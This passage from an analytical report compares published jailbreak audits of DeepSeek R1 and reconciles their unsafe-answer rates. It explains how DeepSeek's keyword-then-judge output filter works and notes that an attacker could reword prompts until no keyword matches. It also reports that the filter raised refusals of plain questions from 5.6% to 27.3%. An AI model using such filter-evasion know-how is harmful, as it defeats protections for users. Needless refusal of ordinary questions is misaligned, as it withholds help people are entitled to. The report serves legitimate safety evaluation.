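| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |

Jailbreaks more than tripled R1's rate of unsafe answers when it had no filter, but halved it when the filter was on. The filter first compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If there is a match, DeepSeek-V3 reviews the exchange against 11 safety standards, and the service withdraws the answer if it breaks one. The first standard includes a specific warning about jailbreaks and role-play, so a jailbreak template may make a message easier to catch than a plain question. The filter removed about 95% of R1's unsafe answers to jailbreaks, but only about 66% of its unsafe answers to plain questions.

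This doesn't prove that DeepSeek's service would resist a determined attacker. DeepSeek paired templates with questions at random, while an attacker could keep rewriting a prompt until it contained none of the keywords. The filter also raised the rejection rate for plain questions from 5.6% to 27.3%, which is a drawback because DeepSeek prefers a safe answer with a warning to a refusal.

The judge, GPT-4o, may account for part of the rise in R1's unsafe rate from 25.2% to 85.9%. For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek changed GPT-4o's instructions to focus more on manipulation. But with the same new instructions, V3's unsafe rate rose by only 19 points and o1's by 3. A stricter judge therefore can't explain most of R1's 61-point rise, unless it also read R1's reasoning and found harmful material there. On HarmBench, hiding the reasoning raised R1's safety score by 23 points without the filter and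 by 7 with it.

"R1" can thus refer to several systems. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without a filter. Many companies can host R1, and a developer who uses one of their APIs gets whatever filter that company has added. An app may add a system prompt and withdraw answers after the model has written them. DeepSeek describes its filter as part of its official service, but doesn't report separate results for its API and its app.

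DeepSeek tested o1 and Claude with their developers' filters on, so the fair comparison is between o1's 12.1% and R1's 4.3% with filters, which would make DeepSeek's service the safer of the two in this test. Comparing o1's 12.1% with R1's 85.9% is unfair because R1 had no filters in that test. The comparison between 94% and 8% in NIST's announcement could have the same flaw, since CAISI probably reached GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 through hosted services. OpenAI's tests of Claude were partly filtered, because Anthropic had relaxed some of its filters.

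Audits can run the same model weights with different settings. Cisco ran R1 at temperature 0, which makes its answers more consistent from run to run. DeepSeek uses 0.6 in its capability tests because temperature 0 makes long reasoning more repetitive. Neither company measured how temperature affects jailbreaks.

The unfiltered rate is the relevant measure of R1's potential for misuse, because anyone can download the model and run it without a filter. A company that offers R1 to customers needs the rate for its own filtered system, which no public audit provides.

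### Auditors' interests and methods

An auditor can influence a result without falsifying anything, by choosing which system to test and which requests and attack to use. Readers can check some of these choices in the published methods.

Cisco sells AI security products, and it said its findings showed the importance of third-party guardrails. This commercial interest gives it a reason to use a powerful attack, which would raise the success rate on every model. The choice of attack doesn't explain the gap between R1 and o1-preview, because Cisco ran the same program on both. Cisco's interest may have influenced its presentation of the results more. Its post focused on R1's failure, though Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly.

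CAISI has a national interest in the results, since the president's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. NIST's announcement doesn't name the jailbreak behind the 94%, so readers can't tell whether another one would have narrowed the gap. But DeepSeek, which has the opposite interest, measured 85.9% on the original R1 without a filter. Because the two organisations have opposing interests, their agreement that R1's own safeguards usually failed against jailbreaks is stronger evidence than either result alone.

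DeepSeek's commentary reflects its interest in a good result. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the model's handling of questions about illegal and criminal behaviour exceptional, which makes sense only with the filter on, when R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of them. Without the filter, the rate was 28.9%, higher than R1's overall rate of 25.2% and about twice Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 14.1%.

Some auditors reported results that went against their interests. OpenAI published the grading errors behind Claude's lower score. One of Krishna's co-authors works at NVIDIA, yet NVIDIA's Nemotron had the highest jailbreak success rate of the three reasoning models in their audit. These examples make deliberate distortion of the results less likely, though they don't rule out bias in the choice of questions or probes.

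### Reconciling the figures for R1

The table lists the main figures for R1 from lowest to highest, with the feature of each test that probably most affected its result. Adversa AI's four prompts come last because they don't give a usable percentage.

| Reported result | Auditor | What it counts | Main reason for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | *DeepSeek-R1* | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks, with the filter | The service rejected 87.3% of the prompts |
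| 25.2% | *DeepSeek-R1* | Unsafe answers to plain questions, without the filter | No jailbreak |
| 34.9% | Krishna and colleagues | Average attempt across 35 probes | Nearly half the probes are DAN prompts, which worked on 26% of attempts |
| 45% | Enkrypt AI | Tests that produced harmful content | Unclear, because the method is unpublished |
| 57% to 78% | Sauter (Promptfoo) | Failures by type of harm | Covers only the ten weakest categories |
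| 65% | Protect AI | Attacks from a prompt library | A different mix of attacks from garak's |
| 84.2% | Zhou and colleagues | 810 adversarial prompts | The prompts worked on most models, including 77% of the time on o3-mini |
| 85.9% | *DeepSeek-R1* | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks, without the filter | Jailbreak templates and no filter |
| 94% | NIST | Malicious requests with one common jailbreak, on R1-0528 | One effective technique instead of an average over many |
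| 100% | Cisco | Requests with at least one successful jailbreak | A search that needed only one success per request |
| 4 of 4 | Adversa AI | One prompt for each of four approaches | Too few prompts to estimate a rate |

Most of these results are compatible. Without a filter, R1 answered a substantial share of harmful requests even when nobody tried to jailbreak it. Average success rates across broad collections of attacks are roughly 35% to 65%, while an effective technique or a persistent search raises the rate above 80%.

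The hardest success rates to reconcile are garak's 26% for DAN prompts and DeepSeek's 85.9%. Both tests used stored jailbreaks on R1 without a search, and both averaged over attempts, so neither the attack budget nor the weighting of other categories can explain the 60-point gap. DeepSeek had 2,232 templates, and some may have been much stronger than the well-known DAN texts. Its questions also covered discrimination and family ethics, where GPT-4o may have marked fairly mild answers as unsafe, while Krishna and colleagues counted only full compliance. Scoring R1's answers to garak's DAN prompts with DeepSeek's judge would show how much of the gap comes from the judging.
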